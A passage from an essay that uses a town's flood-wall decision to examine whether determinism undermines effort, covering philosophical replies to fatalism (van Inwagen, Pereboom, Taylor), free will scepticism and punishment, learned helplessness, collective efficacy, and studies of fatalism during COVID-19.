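The calculation assumes that people can weigh building against not building. Peter van Inwagen argued in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that determinists cannot do this without contradicting themselves. He says that anyone who deliberates between two acts shows that she believes she can do either. In his view, determinism would mean that she can do only one, so a councillor who believes in determinism and still deliberates about her vote has contradictory beliefs.

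Van Inwagen gives the example of a man in a room with two doors. The man knows that one of them is locked, but not which one. In van Inwagen's view, the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by, and can at most decide which door to try first.

A compatibilist can reply that the councillor is able to vote either way in the sense that matters, even if determinism is true. Tomis Kapitan and Derk Pereboom give a reply that doesn't depend on compatibilism, which Pereboom, a free will sceptic, rejects. They argue that an option needs to be open only as far as the deliberator knows. Determinism implies that the councillor's vote is already settled, but until she has thought about it, nothing she knows rules out either vote.

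The two-door case is a problem for the simplest form of this reply, because the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by even though, as far as he knows, either might be the unlocked one. Pereboom therefore adds that a deliberator must believe that if she judges one option best, she will, in normal conditions, take it for that reason. The man does not believe this, because he knows that one of the doors will stay shut however good his reasons for choosing it. The councillor meets this condition because she expects to raise her hand for whichever side she finds more convincing, and determinism gives her no reason to doubt that she will.

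Van Inwagen could insist that people who deliberate believe both options are really possible, not just possible for all they know. Whether they do is partly a psychological question and is hard to settle by argument. But even if he is right, the councillor is mistaken about herself, and her estimates about the wall still hold, with expected losses of 15 and 60. Van Inwagen concludes that people should believe in free will, not that they should stop deliberating.

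### When the outcome is already known

If people can deliberate only about options that are open as far as they know, then someone who already knows what she will do cannot deliberate about it. Suppose an infallible forecaster tells the councillor on Monday that she will vote for the wall on Friday. If she believes him, she is in much the same position as someone who made up her mind last week. She has nothing left to decide, but she can still vote for the wall because she fears the river. The forecaster presumably got his prediction right by knowing about that fear.

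Determinism does not imply that anyone can predict people's decisions, and announcing a prediction could make it false. A stubborn councillor, for example, might do the opposite of whatever she is told she will do.

Forecasts about the river are more common and can do more harm. Suppose the engineer expects the town to build the wall and announces that the town has a 95% chance of staying dry. Residents feel safe and cancel the wall, and the chance falls to 40%. They treated staying dry as a simple fact when, in Chrysippus's terms, it was co-fated with the wall. Origen made a related point about the oracle that warned Laius that if he had a son, the son would kill him. The oracle told Laius what would happen if he had a son, and he remained free not to have one.

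Some forecasts do make an effort pointless. If the engineer finds that the river will rise above any wall the town could afford, a flood is equally likely with or without a wall. The fatalist's table then gives the right answer, and the town should spend its money on moving people to higher ground. But the reason is the engineer's finding about the river, and it holds whether or not determinism is true.

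### Taylor's fatalism without causes

In 1962 the philosopher Richard Taylor published an argument for fatalism that does not mention causes or laws of nature. As Todd and Fischer explain in *Introduction*, logical fatalists use this kind of argument to conclude that nobody can act otherwise. Showing that determinism leaves room for effort therefore does not answer Taylor's argument.

His example was a commander who can order a sea battle. Applied to the flood wall, the argument needs an unrealistically good wall, so that building it guarantees that the town stays dry and not building it guarantees a flood. Taylor assumes that every statement, including one about the future, is either true or false. He also assumes that nobody can do something if a condition necessary for it is missing, even if the condition concerns a later time. The argument then runs as follows:

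1. If the town is going to flood, it cannot build the wall, because building requires that no flood follows.
2. If the town is not going to flood, it cannot leave the wall unbuilt, because leaving it unbuilt requires that a flood follows.
3. Either the town is going to flood or it is not.
4. So either the town cannot build the wall or it cannot leave the wall unbuilt.

Taylor argued that future events limit what people can do now, just as past events do. If there was no sea battle yesterday, nobody can read an accurate headline today reporting one. Hardly anyone disputes this, and he thought it arbitrary to treat the future differently.

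The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry identifies the weak point as the assumption that people can never do something if a necessary condition for it is missing. One necessary condition of building a wall is that one builds it, so the assumption implies, without any premise about floods, that a town that does not build a wall could not have built one. The assumption therefore already contains the conclusion. It sounds plausible because people confuse it with a weaker one, that nobody can do something if a necessary condition is missing *and they cannot bring that condition about*. The town can bring about a dry future by building the wall, so the weaker assumption does not yield Taylor's conclusion.

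Another response, which goes back to Aristotle and which Taylor himself suggested, is to deny that statements about such future events are true or false yet. The novelist David Foster Wallace wrote a different reply as a student, which Sher (2015) later simplified and extended. Wallace separated two claims that Taylor's argument conflates. If the town is under water today, it follows that it did not build the wall last year, but not that it was unable to build it then.

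Even if Taylor was right, his conclusion would matter little to the town. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) argues that people who refute the claim that human choices have no influence on the future are attacking something no philosophical fatalist believes. This is a fair complaint about how people treat Taylor, whose argument depends on choices having effects. The argument works only because building the wall guarantees a dry town, so he cannot conclude that the wall is useless. If he is right, the residents could not have voted differently, but their vote still keeps them dry.

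### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows that determinism gives nobody a good reason to stop trying, but only evidence about how people who believe in determinism reason can settle whether they see this. The reply also does not answer Smilansky's worry about excuses.

The calculation also does not show that one person's contribution matters, because it treats the town as a single decision-maker. If the town will build the wall with or without one household's money, that household faces the same chance of a flood whether it pays or not. The fatalist's comparison of the choices, though wrong for the town, therefore gives the household the right answer about its own losses.

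## The case that doubting free will would improve public policy

Some free will sceptics expect society to gain if people stop believing in free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them optimistic sceptics and counts Derk Pereboom, Bruce Waller, Neil Levy and Gregg Caruso among them. They agree with Smilansky that nobody deserves blame in the basic sense, but they would correct the public's illusion, which he would leave alone.

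A household may well refuse to pay for the flood wall if its chance of being flooded is the same whether or not it pays. Its neighbours will probably call it selfish. The optimistic sceptics would rather the town find out why so many households refuse and change the causes, for example by adding the cost to the property tax bill.

### Quarantine instead of retribution

The sceptics have worked out their proposals in most detail for crime. Caruso, in *Retributivism, Free Will, and the Public Health-Quarantine Model*, rejects the view that the state should make criminals suffer because they deserve it. One of his reasons is that people's characters depend on luck. A burglar acts from a character that his genes, parents and friends gave him. He may have tried to improve it, but how well he managed depended on the character he started with and on more luck. As Levy puts it, "we cannot undo the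 effects of luck with more luck". This argument applies even if determinism is false.

Caruso has another argument for people who find that one unconvincing. He thinks that anyone who wants to inflict serious harm must justify it to a high standard of proof, and that the case for free will is too uncertain to meet it.

The state still has to deal with dangerous people, and Pereboom compares them to carriers of a contagious disease. A carrier doesn't deserve to lose her freedom, but health officials may isolate her to protect everyone else. Pereboom thinks the state may restrain a violent man for the same reason. As with the carrier, the state has to choose the mildest restriction that keeps other people safe, and it has no reason to make his life worse than that requires.

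Caruso built on this comparison in *Free Will Skepticism and Criminal Behavior*, which sets out his public health-quarantine model. Health officials need quarantine only when they have failed to prevent an outbreak, and he argues prevention should be the main job of criminal justice too. In *Public Health and Safety* (2017), he connects the social conditions that make people ill with those that lead them into crime.

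Suppose a farmer keeps cutting through the river bank to water his fields, which puts the town at risk of flooding. Under Caruso's model, the town may stop him, and may keep him away from the bank if nothing milder works. But it should also find out why he needs the water, and laying him a pipe might work better.

*Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of Caruso's book on punishment, raises the worry that people may cheat and steal if they don't expect to suffer for it. Many free will sceptics accept sanctions that deter crime, but Caruso thinks deterrence alone cannot justify harming offenders, and he relies on society's right to defend itself and on prevention. Quarantining offenders would presumably deter some people anyway, since people dislike losing their freedom.

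A harder problem is that disease carriers lose their freedom without having done anything wrong. The same reasoning could justify locking up people who are merely likely to be violent. The rule about the mildest restriction gives them some protection, but only to the extent that officials can tell who is dangerous.

### Whether doubters want less punishment

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted in 2004 that neuroscience would push the law away from retribution. They thought that people who learned how brains produce behaviour would stop believing in the kind of free will that retribution needs. Those people would still have reasons to punish for its consequences, such as preventing crime, because these reasons don't depend on what anyone deserves.

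Shariff, Greene and colleagues tested the idea in four studies in *Free Will and Punishment* (2014). Among 244 Americans, belief in free will correlated at 0.24 with support for retribution, but hardly at all (−0.02) with support for punishment that benefits society.

The second study isolated the wish for retribution. In it, 46 students read about a man who had beaten someone to death. He was going to spend two years in a treatment that almost always worked, and both sides in court agreed that detaining him any longer would deter nobody. Further time in prison could therefore only be retribution. Students who had first read Crick's attack on free will recommended about five years of it, compared with about ten for those who had read a neutral passage. The difference is a Cohen's d of 0.82. (Cohen's d is the same measure as Hedges' g, but without the correction for small samples.)

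In the third study, 88 students read articles about either brain research or nuclear power and headache remedies. The brain articles never mentioned free will, but students who read them blamed the man less (d = 0.52) and recommended shorter sentences (d = 0.45).

The fourth study is much weaker than its authors suggest. Students on a neuroscience course recommended lighter sentences after ten weeks than at the start, and their average fell from 3.41 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale. But students on a geography course also became slightly more lenient, from 3.32 to 3.08, and the two changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). The study therefore gives little reason to think that learning neuroscience made students more lenient.

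The samples are all small, and researchers have since pooled experiments on punishment to get a more reliable estimate. The original paper also has a corrigendum.

Shariff and Vohs (2014), in *World Without Free Will*, write that people who doubt free will treat lawbreakers much as they would viruses or raging floods, wanting protection but not revenge. If so, doubting free will need not weaken support for penalties that keep people safe. A resident who doubts free will could still want to fine a developer for draining a wetland that absorbs floodwater, as long as the fine stops other developers from doing the same.

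### From blame to circumstances

The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky made the case against free will to a wide audience in *Determined* (2023). He argues that everything a person does comes from genes, upbringing, past experience and the state of the brain at that moment, and that a society that accepted this would be more compassionate. The environmental writer Richard Heinberg applied the book's argument to climate change in Resilience's *Can we save the world without free will?* (2023).

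Heinberg complains that many environmental articles are sermons about leaf blowers, electric cars and recycling bins. They treat consumerism as a personal failing, while he thinks it has historical causes. In his account, American government and business leaders encouraged people to spend during the Great Depression, when factories stood idle and millions had no work, through advertising, consumer credit and goods that would soon need replacing. The economy came to depend on constant growth in spending, and a shopper who decides to buy less doesn't change that.

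Heinberg owns an electric car and solar panels, and says he doesn't deserve a medal for them. By the same reasoning, a woman who drives a huge SUV and flies to Las Vegas for fun doesn't deserve blame. He still wants society to discourage what she does, but says "it's nothing personal".

Free will sceptics argue that if behaviour has causes, governments should address shared risks by changing those causes. Telling people to behave better leaves most of those causes unchanged. A government can instead raise the price of fuel, make clean electricity the default, add bus routes, or reform institutions that reward waste.

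This is sensible advice, but it depends little on free will scepticism. People who believe in free will also know that drivers buy less petrol when it costs more. Appeals to conscience are causes too, since a speech that persuades a man to insulate his loft has caused the insulation just as a subsidy would have. Heinberg himself promises to keep using every persuasive technique he knows. Whether a government should rely on prices or speeches depends on which works better, and determinism doesn't settle that.

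Scepticism about free will could make more difference to how people feel about each other. Residents may find it easier to agree on a charge that everyone pays if they don't see the households that refuse to pay as villains. Heinberg thinks identifying villains can help people seize power but is a poor way to solve a problem like climate change, because it alienates so many people.

He gives no evidence for this, and anger at polluters also brings people into campaigns. Pereboom answers that people could replace resentment with disappointment, sorrow and resolve, which he thinks communicate the same disapproval and do less harm. That may be true between friends, but it is less clear that sorrow would draw people to a public meeting.

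### Spinoza on understanding causes

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who denied free will, argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that people gain power to act by understanding causes. Someone is powerless against a danger he fears until he understands what produces it. Spinoza also thought that emotions have less power over people who see events as necessary. For example, a loss hurts less when we realise that nothing could have prevented it.

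Doubting free will can easily turn into fatalism. A woman who lost her house in last year's flood may take comfort in thinking that nothing could have saved it. If her neighbour thinks the same about his house, which is still standing, he has no reason to protect it. It would help him to understand the causes he and the town can still change, such as the height of the river bank.

Taylor (2023), in *Climate anxiety, fatalism and the capacity to act*, applies Spinoza's philosophy to people who feel too frightened about the climate to act. On Taylor's reading, fear weakens people when they respond to uncertainty with paralysing fantasies instead of trying to understand its causes. He recommends public discussion, in something like a citizens' assembly, where people can learn about the danger, debate what to do and find out that others share their fears. He cites a survey in which 66% of Americans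 said global warming was at least somewhat important to them, but 62% rarely or never discussed it with family or friends.

Like the sceptics, Taylor thinks campaigners pay too much attention to personal lifestyles. He says this invites accusations of hypocrisy, such as the complaint that the boat that took the activist Greta Thunberg to New York contained non-recyclable plastic. But his argument is about what people gain by deliberating together, so someone who believes in free will could accept all of it.

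### When people think about choice

The closest experimental evidence for the sceptics' hopes comes from *The Unanticipated Interpersonal and Societal Consequences of Choice* (Savani, Stephens and Markus, 2011), which reported five studies of how having the idea of choice in mind affects people. In some of them, American students watched a video of a man doing ordinary things, such as opening a letter or selecting a CD. Half pressed a key whenever he made a choice, and the other half whenever he touched an object.

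The students then gave their opinions on public policies. Yong (2011) reports in *Not my concern* that those who had looked for choices were less likely to support environmental taxes on cars that use a lot of fuel, a requirement for homeowners to install good insulation, and affirmative action, even though the researchers had given them clear evidence for each policy. These students were more likely to support policies that expand individual rights, such as legalising marijuana.

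Thinking about choice also affected how students saw people in trouble. In one study, 54 students read about misfortunes such as heart attacks and car accidents, and those who had looked for choices blamed the victims more. In another, 26 American students either chose small items such as pens and key chains or described an item that the experimenter had chosen. Those who had chosen felt less empathy for a starving seven-year-old boy in Mali. The researchers found no such effect among 47 students in India.

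The questions about fuel taxes and insulation are a good match for a flood wall, since those policies also require individuals to give something up for a shared benefit. But some of the groups were tiny, and people can express support in a questionnaire without giving anything up. In *What Counts as a Choice?*, the research network FORRT lists three attempts to repeat a related 2010 study by Savani and others on whether Indians see fewer actions as choices than Americans do. One failed, one had mixed results and one succeeded, but none tested support for policies.

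In *A choice mind-set increases the acceptance and maintenance of wealth inequality* (2012), Savani and Rattan reported six more experiments, in which thinking about choice made Americans more accepting of inequality. According to PsyPost's *Thinking about choice diminishes concern for wealth inequality*, thinking about choice reduced support for redistribution but not for spending on public goods in general. Flood walls are public goods, so this result weakens the case for applying the research to them.

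### Choice is not the same as free will

None of these experiments was designed to change what participants believed about free will, and pressing a key when a man touches a letter does not make a student a determinist. Believing in free will also differs from believing that people are responsible for their own fortunes. Someone can think that the poor choose freely but have only bad options, and a determinist can think that a rich woman earned her money through hard work while also thinking that her effort had causes.

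Sceptics can point to some evidence that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to explain other people's behaviour by character rather than situation. FORRT lists a successful replication of this research in 2024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also links belief in free will to the belief that people generally get what they deserve, which is associated with blaming victims.

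Mercier, Wiwad and colleagues (2020) tested the connection directly in *Does Belief in Free Will Increase Support for Economic Inequality?* Their first study, of 619 Americans, found that people who believed more in free will were more accepting of inequality, though the relation shrank from 0.27 to 0.11 after controlling for income, politics and other differences. They then showed people a video of just under three minutes that argued either for or against free will. Among the 836 who passed an attention check, the two groups differed by 0.25 standard deviations in belief in free will, but by only 0.03 in support for inequality and 0.04 in support for redistribution. Neither of the latter two differences was significant.

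This doesn't prove that the belief has no effect. Mercier and colleagues estimated that a change of one standard deviation in belief would change support for inequality by about 0.10, so the effect to expect from their video was:

0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025

Even a sample of 836 people gave only about a 15% chance of detecting an effect that small, though such an effect would hardly matter to a government.

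They also asked people to imagine two universes, one where earlier events determine every decision and one where they don't. The 834 people who considered both found inequality slightly more acceptable in the universe without determinism, rating it 5.56 on a ten-point scale compared with 5.27. When another 1,606 people each read about only one universe, the difference fell to 0.09 points and was no longer statistically significant.

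In other research, an online game that simulates living in poverty had much larger effects, between 0.20 and 0.48 standard deviations. Mercier and colleagues conclude that people's beliefs about the immediate causes of poverty matter more than their beliefs about free will. The same may be true of the flood wall, since a resident who learns that her neighbours refuse to pay because they can't afford it may well change her mind about them without changing her mind about free will.

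### Whether blaming the system discourages people

Seeing everything as the product of a system could also make people give up. Heinberg describes consumerism as "a thoroughly determined characteristic of the American economic system" and sees "an inevitability" in the path that led from early human societies to climate change. He thinks that no American politician will publicly argue for a smaller economy, and that most people will probably change their minds only when their circumstances change. This could leave readers unsure who would change those circumstances.

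Heinberg answers that new information helps change people's minds, and that genes and experience have prepared some people to respond to it sooner than others, so those people can start. This is a version of Chrysippus's reply, in which the campaign is as much a part of the causal chain as the law it brings about. The logic holds, but the essay emphasizes inevitability so much that it may still leave readers feeling helpless.

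Heinberg reports that Sapolsky finds little reliable evidence that people who disbelieve in free will become incapable of acting, though Sapolsky acknowledges that they are somewhat more likely to be depressed. Other sceptics compare warnings about disbelief to the old fear that morality would collapse if people stopped believing in God. They argue that the experiments on cheating and helping used texts that misrepresent their view, and that the effects might fade once people understood it better. These are fair reasons to doubt the warnings, but they apply equally to short experiments that favour the sceptics, such as those on punishment.

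Sceptics also have an answer to Smilansky's worry about excuses. A council that has given up on blame can still ask who will organise the sandbags and charge households that don't turn up. It would justify the charge as a way to get sandbags filled, which doesn't depend on what anyone deserves.

Research on choice suggests that a town that talks only about systems might make its residents less persistent. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan, Savani and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which negotiators who had recalled their own past choices persisted longer, ignored ultimatums and got better results. Getting a flood wall built takes that kind of persistence, often over years of meetings, as well as a majority willing to pay. Reminding residents that they have choices might therefore help them campaign for the wall but make them more reluctant to pay taxes for it. Madan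 and colleagues suggest that governments could reduce this reluctance by presenting a shared policy as something people choose.

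## The view that belief in one's power over the danger is what counts

Mercier and colleagues concluded that beliefs about the immediate causes of poverty matter more to people's politics than beliefs about free will. Psychologists who study helplessness and protest, and economists who study risk, have a similar view of effort, though most never mention free will. On this view, a resident's effort to prevent a flood depends heavily on whether she thinks that a wall would hold back the river and that she and her neighbours can get one built, and hardly at all on whether she thinks her choices have earlier causes.

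If this view is right, the warnings about determinism and the hopes of the free will sceptics both concern the wrong belief. People will fill sandbags if they trust the engineer and stay at home if they think the river is unstoppable, whether they are determinists or firm believers in free will.

### Dogs that stopped trying

In the 1960s, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania noticed that dogs that had received unavoidable electric shocks later failed to learn a simple escape. In *Learned Helplessness*, Maier and Seligman (1976) describe the experiment they ran in 1967 to find out why. They used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could turn off each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second was paired with one from the first and received the same shocks, but pressing its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks.

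A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier. The dogs that had been able to turn off the shocks did well, as did those that had received none. Six of the eight dogs whose panels had done nothing failed completely to escape. They were physically able to jump, since helpless dogs sometimes crossed the barrier between shocks, and often bounded across it when someone opened a door on the far side at the end of a session.

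The paired dogs had received identical shocks, so the shocks alone could not explain the difference. Maier and Seligman proposed that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered and expected this to continue. They defined an outcome as uncontrollable if no act the animal could try would make it more or less likely. A determinist can accept this definition, since a dog that can turn off a shock by pressing a panel has control even if earlier causes made it press the panel.

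People showed similar effects. Students who had faced unsolvable problems or inescapable noise did worse at later tasks, such as solving anagrams that all followed the same pattern. Maier and Seligman thought that helplessness also makes it harder to notice when an action has worked. After years of useless meetings, a resident might therefore attribute it to luck when the council mends a drain he complained about.

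Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shocks between 1965 and 1969, roughly a third did not become helpless and later escaped normally. About 5% of dogs that had received no such shocks failed to learn to escape. The researchers suspected that the dogs' lives before they came to the laboratory explained both exceptions.

### Why the researchers reversed their theory

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their explanation. They now think that passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged suffering, and that animals learn that they have control. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) sets out the evidence, most of which comes from male rats that could stop shocks to their tails by turning a wheel. Prolonged shocks strongly activate a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes rats passive and fearful. If a rat can stop the shocks,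 part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and reduces those cells' activity.

When the researchers switched off that part of the cortex, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual but later behaved as if they had never had control. When they activated it in rats that could not stop the shocks, those rats later escaped well. The revision also explains why helplessness in these experiments wears off after two or three days, which is puzzling if the helplessness is learned. The benefits of control last much longer. Rats that had controlled shocks at 35 days old were still protected 56 days later.

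According to the original theory, years of failure taught the helpless resident that he was powerless. Years of worrying about the river may instead, on the revised theory, have made him passive without teaching him anything, and he lacks the experience of making something happen. Helping to mend that drain might then do more for him than hearing that the wall would work.

The revision is still open to dispute. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) argues that the evidence for it is not yet sufficient, and a 2025 review, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still describes helplessness as learned. Baratta and colleagues themselves report a large exception, as control did not protect female rats. The females turned the wheel just as well as the males but relied more on brain circuits for habits. Control did protect them when the researchers switched off those circuits or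 blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex. The experiments are also very different from flood protection, because turning the wheel stops a shock at once, while a flood wall may stand for forty years before there is a flood.

### Self-efficacy and group efficacy

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea of self-efficacy in the 1970s, distinguished between believing that an act would work and believing that one can do it. A resident may be sure that sandbags keep out water but doubt that she can lift them. Bandura later applied the idea to groups, which let researchers study whether people act together because they think they can succeed together.

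*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) pooled studies of protest. Across 53 samples totalling 12,758 people, collective efficacy (which the paper calls "group efficacy") correlated at 0.34 with collective action, which included supporting a protest, intending to join one and taking part. The correlation was 0.36 in studies that allowed conclusions about cause because researchers had either changed people's sense of efficacy or measured it before the action.

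That is a respectable effect, but a sense of injustice and identification with the group also correlated with action, at 0.35 and 0.38 respectively. The correlation for belief in the group's power ranged from about zero to 0.80 across samples.

A much larger analysis by Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model*, covered 403 samples and 123,707 people and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. In its online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, efficacy correlated at 0.40 with intentions and attitudes but only 0.24 with behaviour, so it shared about 6% of its variation with behaviour. Seven studies that allowed conclusions about cause averaged 0.40, though seven is few for such a central claim.

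These correlations do not show that efficacy matters more than belief in free will. Among the day labourers whom Stillman and colleagues studied, belief in free will had a similar correlation, 0.30, with supervisors' ratings. The case for efficacy is stronger mainly because it rests on studies of far more people and on some evidence about cause. But the pooled studies are about protest, and a resident who would sign a petition for a wall might still object to paying for it.

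Researchers have measured efficacy in many ways. Hamann, Wullenkord and colleagues (2024), in *Believing That We Can Change Our World for the Better*, write that many people do not act together on climate change or inequality because they feel they or their group cannot make a difference. They propose sorting such beliefs by who acts, what they do and what they aim to achieve. This is useful because a resident can be confident that the town could build a wall but doubt that her own letter to the council would help.

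### When acting is worth the cost

The sociologist Bert Klandermans proposed in 1984 that people's motives for joining a protest depend on how much they value its goal multiplied by how likely they think it is to succeed. A decision rule along these lines is that it is worth acting if:

change in the chance of success × value of success > cost

For the flood wall, the town's expected benefit is 0.55 × 100 = 55, well above the cost of 10. The rule does not include belief in free will. If an outcome is uncontrollable in Maier and Seligman's sense, acting does not change its chance, so no value is high enough to justify even a small cost.

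A resident can arrive at zero in three ways. She may think that nobody can stop the river because it will rise above any wall. She may think that a wall would work but that the town will never build one. Or she may think that her own share is too small to affect whether the town builds it. Only the first belief is fatalism in the strict sense, because it alone implies that the outcome is the same whatever anyone does. A resident who thinks that the town will never build the wall, or that her own $1,000 is too little to matter, can still agree that the town would stay dry if enough people paid.

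She needs different evidence in each case. An engineer can tell her whether the river would overtop the wall, but knows no more than she does about whether the neighbours will pay. Her pessimism about the neighbours can also be self-fulfilling. If every household expects the others to refuse, they will all refuse, and each will think it judged the others correctly.

Whether one share is too small depends on what the resident values. Suppose that the figures are in millions of dollars, that contributions are voluntary, and that costs and flood damage fall equally on 10,000 households. Each household's share is $1,000, and the wall would save each an average of $5,500 in damage. If she cares only about her own house, paying makes sense only if it raises the chance that the town builds the wall by more than:

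1,000 / 5,500 = 0.18

One payment will almost never do that. But if she cares about every house as much as her own, the saving is $55 million, and her payment is worth making if it raises the chance by one in 55,000. So a selfish resident and a public-spirited one can agree about how little one payment does and still make opposite decisions.

Confidence can also lead people to think that contributing wouldn't change the chance of success. Van Zomeren and colleagues report an argument by the psychologist Robert Folger that people with too much faith in their group may think change will come with or without them. On this rule, a resident who is certain that the town will build the wall has as little reason to contribute as one who is certain that it won't.

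### Why a greater danger can reduce effort

People can have less reason to take care as a danger grows, because a precaution may do less to change a larger risk. Economists call taking less care for this reason rational fatalism.

Suppose that during a pandemic a man plans to meet n people this week. Each has a chance b of being infectious, independently of the others, and meeting an infectious person always infects him. His chance of escaping infection is (1 − b)ⁿ. If he cancels one meeting, it rises to (1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹. Cancelling therefore lowers his risk by:

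(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹ − (1 − b)ⁿ = b(1 − b)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten meetings planned, the figures are:

| Chance that each person is infectious | Risk if he meets all ten | Reduction from cancelling one | Reduction from cancelling all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.401 | 0.032 | 0.401 |
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.039 | 0.651 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Cancelling one meeting does the most good when b is 1/n, which is 0.1 here. When half the people he meets are infectious, cancelling one achieves almost nothing because one of the other nine will almost certainly infect him.

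He is not helpless, however, because cancelling all ten meetings does more good the worse the pandemic gets. The calculation only gives him a reason to skip small precautions. It also treats b as fixed, but b would fall if everyone in town cancelled a few meetings, because fewer people would be infectious.

Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, give a more general model. A person who avoids socialising still has a chance p of catching the virus, for example while buying food. Socialising brings a further chance q, so it adds q(1 − p) to the risk. The example above follows the same formula, with q as the risk from one meeting and p as the risk from the other nine.

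If people come to think that the virus is more infectious, both p and q go up. They become less careful if the rise in p outweighs the rise in q, which happens when:

p + δq > 1

Here δ is how fast p rises compared with q. If the two rise equally fast, δ is 1, and people become fatalistic only if they think socialising gives them at least a 75% chance of catching the virus. If p rises faster than q, people can become fatalistic at a lower risk. In the example with ten meetings, the turning point comes at an overall risk of 65%.

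Michael Kremer had published a similar model of sexual behaviour and AIDS in 1996. According to Akesson and colleagues, Jason Kerwin later found fatalism about HIV among some groups in Malawi, though not on average.

### The COVID-19 experiments

Akesson and colleagues tested the idea on 3,610 people in the United States and Britain between 26 and 29 March 2020. They told one group that, according to studies, a person with the virus infects two others on average, and told another group that the number was five. Both statements were true, because estimates at the time ranged from one to six. A third group received no information.

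People vastly overestimated how infectious the virus was. Those who received no information thought on average that one person would infect about 29 others. The messages lowered the average to about 21 for those who read that the number was two and 26 for those who read that it was five.

The researchers then asked people how likely they were to take three precautions over the next week, and over an average week two months later if the outbreak was still going on. Among those who had read "two", 93.2% said they were likely to avoid meeting people at high risk during the next week. The figure was 2.3 percentage points lower among those who had read "five", and the gap was 2.6 points for two months later. For frequent handwashing, the gap was 1.3 points for two months later and not significant for the next week. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to work from home.

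Akesson and colleagues compared these gaps with the difference in beliefs and estimated that people became about 0.5 percentage points less likely to avoid those at high risk for each additional person they thought a carrier would infect. The figure for handwashing at two months was 0.26 points. These estimates assume that the messages affected intentions only by changing how infectious people thought the virus was.

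The experiment is good evidence that some people respond to a greater danger by planning to do less. It is weaker evidence for the model, because the clearest result concerned a precaution that mainly protects other people. Akesson and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to risks to others, since a man may visit his grandmother because he thinks she will catch the virus anyway. They also suggest that people may have seen less social value in slowing a virus that would infect nearly everyone.

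The effects were small, and nobody checked whether people did what they said they would, which makes one of the paper's calculations hard to trust. It estimates that if people believed, on average, that each carrier infects eight fewer people, the effect on handwashing alone would prevent deaths valued at $3.7 billion or more in the United States. But about 98% of those who had read "two" already said they would wash their hands frequently, so stated intentions had little room to improve. The paper says that such a novel finding needs replication.

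*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) reports a different experiment, run during the same few days with 851 Americans. Some read an article arguing that the virus was unstoppable and should be left to run its course. Others read an article arguing that social distancing worked, and the rest read nothing. The fatalistic article made people slightly more fatalistic (d = 0.17) but did not lower their support for measures such as distancing and lockdowns (d = 0.00). The optimistic article reduced fatalism (d = −0.22) and raised support (d = 0.21).

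Fatalism and support correlated at −0.78, which is very large for this kind of research. Much of the correlation probably comes from overlap between the questionnaires. For example, the fatalism questionnaire included a question about whether staying at home makes a difference, and the support questionnaire included one about whether people planned to stay isolated. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the fatalistic article would have lowered support by only about 0.17 × 0.78 = 0.13 standard deviations, and the groups were too small to rule out an effect of that size.

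The answers to single questions show a difference that is obscured in a total score for fatalism. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave an average of 4.1 to the statement that forces they could not influence controlled the spread of the virus, but only 3.0 to the statement that there was no effective way to stop it, and 2.4 to the statement that what they did made no real difference because "whatever will be will be". Many people evidently felt that the pandemic was largely out of their hands without concluding that precautions were pointless.

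Hayes and Clerk also found that more fatalistic people were more depressed but less afraid. They cite research suggesting that people sometimes want to feel helpless because it excuses them from acting and calms them. Leibniz suspected a similar motive in people who used lazy reason to avoid a healthier diet.

### Political fatalism

Political fatalism is the belief that human action cannot transform society. A resident may agree that a wall would work and that the town could afford it, but think that the landowners along the river will always get their way. She can believe this and still be sure that she and the landowners have free will.

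Although she may say change is impossible, her belief is mostly about what other people will do. A river rises whether or not anyone cooperates, but landowners keep their influence only as long as councillors vote for them and officials carry out their wishes. If enough of these people acted differently, the landowners would lose that influence. That doesn't make her pessimism unreasonable. If the landowners can get their opponents sacked or arrested, she may be right that a campaign has almost no chance.

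People can also believe that a transformation is bound to come. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels called the victory of the working class inevitable, yet urged workers to fight for it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that this was consistent, since they thought socialism was inevitable because of what rational people would do. In the same way, an overwhelmingly strong army is bound to win but still has to fight. Chrysippus would have called the victory and the struggle co-fated. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci thought faith in inevitable victory had given defeated movements the strength to carry on, but would make them passive once they were in a position to lead.

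Research on protest suggests that belief in success matters less in struggles against deep-rooted disadvantages, where political fatalism is most tempting. Van Zomeren and colleagues found that efficacy predicted action against such disadvantages less well than action over a particular event or decision, though the difference narrowly missed significance once they allowed for differences in research methods. Identification with the group predicted both kinds of action equally well. So some people may keep campaigning against powerful landowners because they identify with the other campaigners, even if they doubt they will win.

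## Whether people take determinism to mean fatalism

The philosophers' reply to the idle argument helps a town only if residents understand it. Someone who becomes convinced that earlier causes fix every choice still has to see that a wall would hold back the river and that her vote could help get it built. Stillman and colleagues assumed that ordinary people would not see this and treat determinism as close to fatalism. Experimental philosophers have been using surveys and experiments to test that assumption since the mid-2000s.

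### Whether decisions matter in a determined universe

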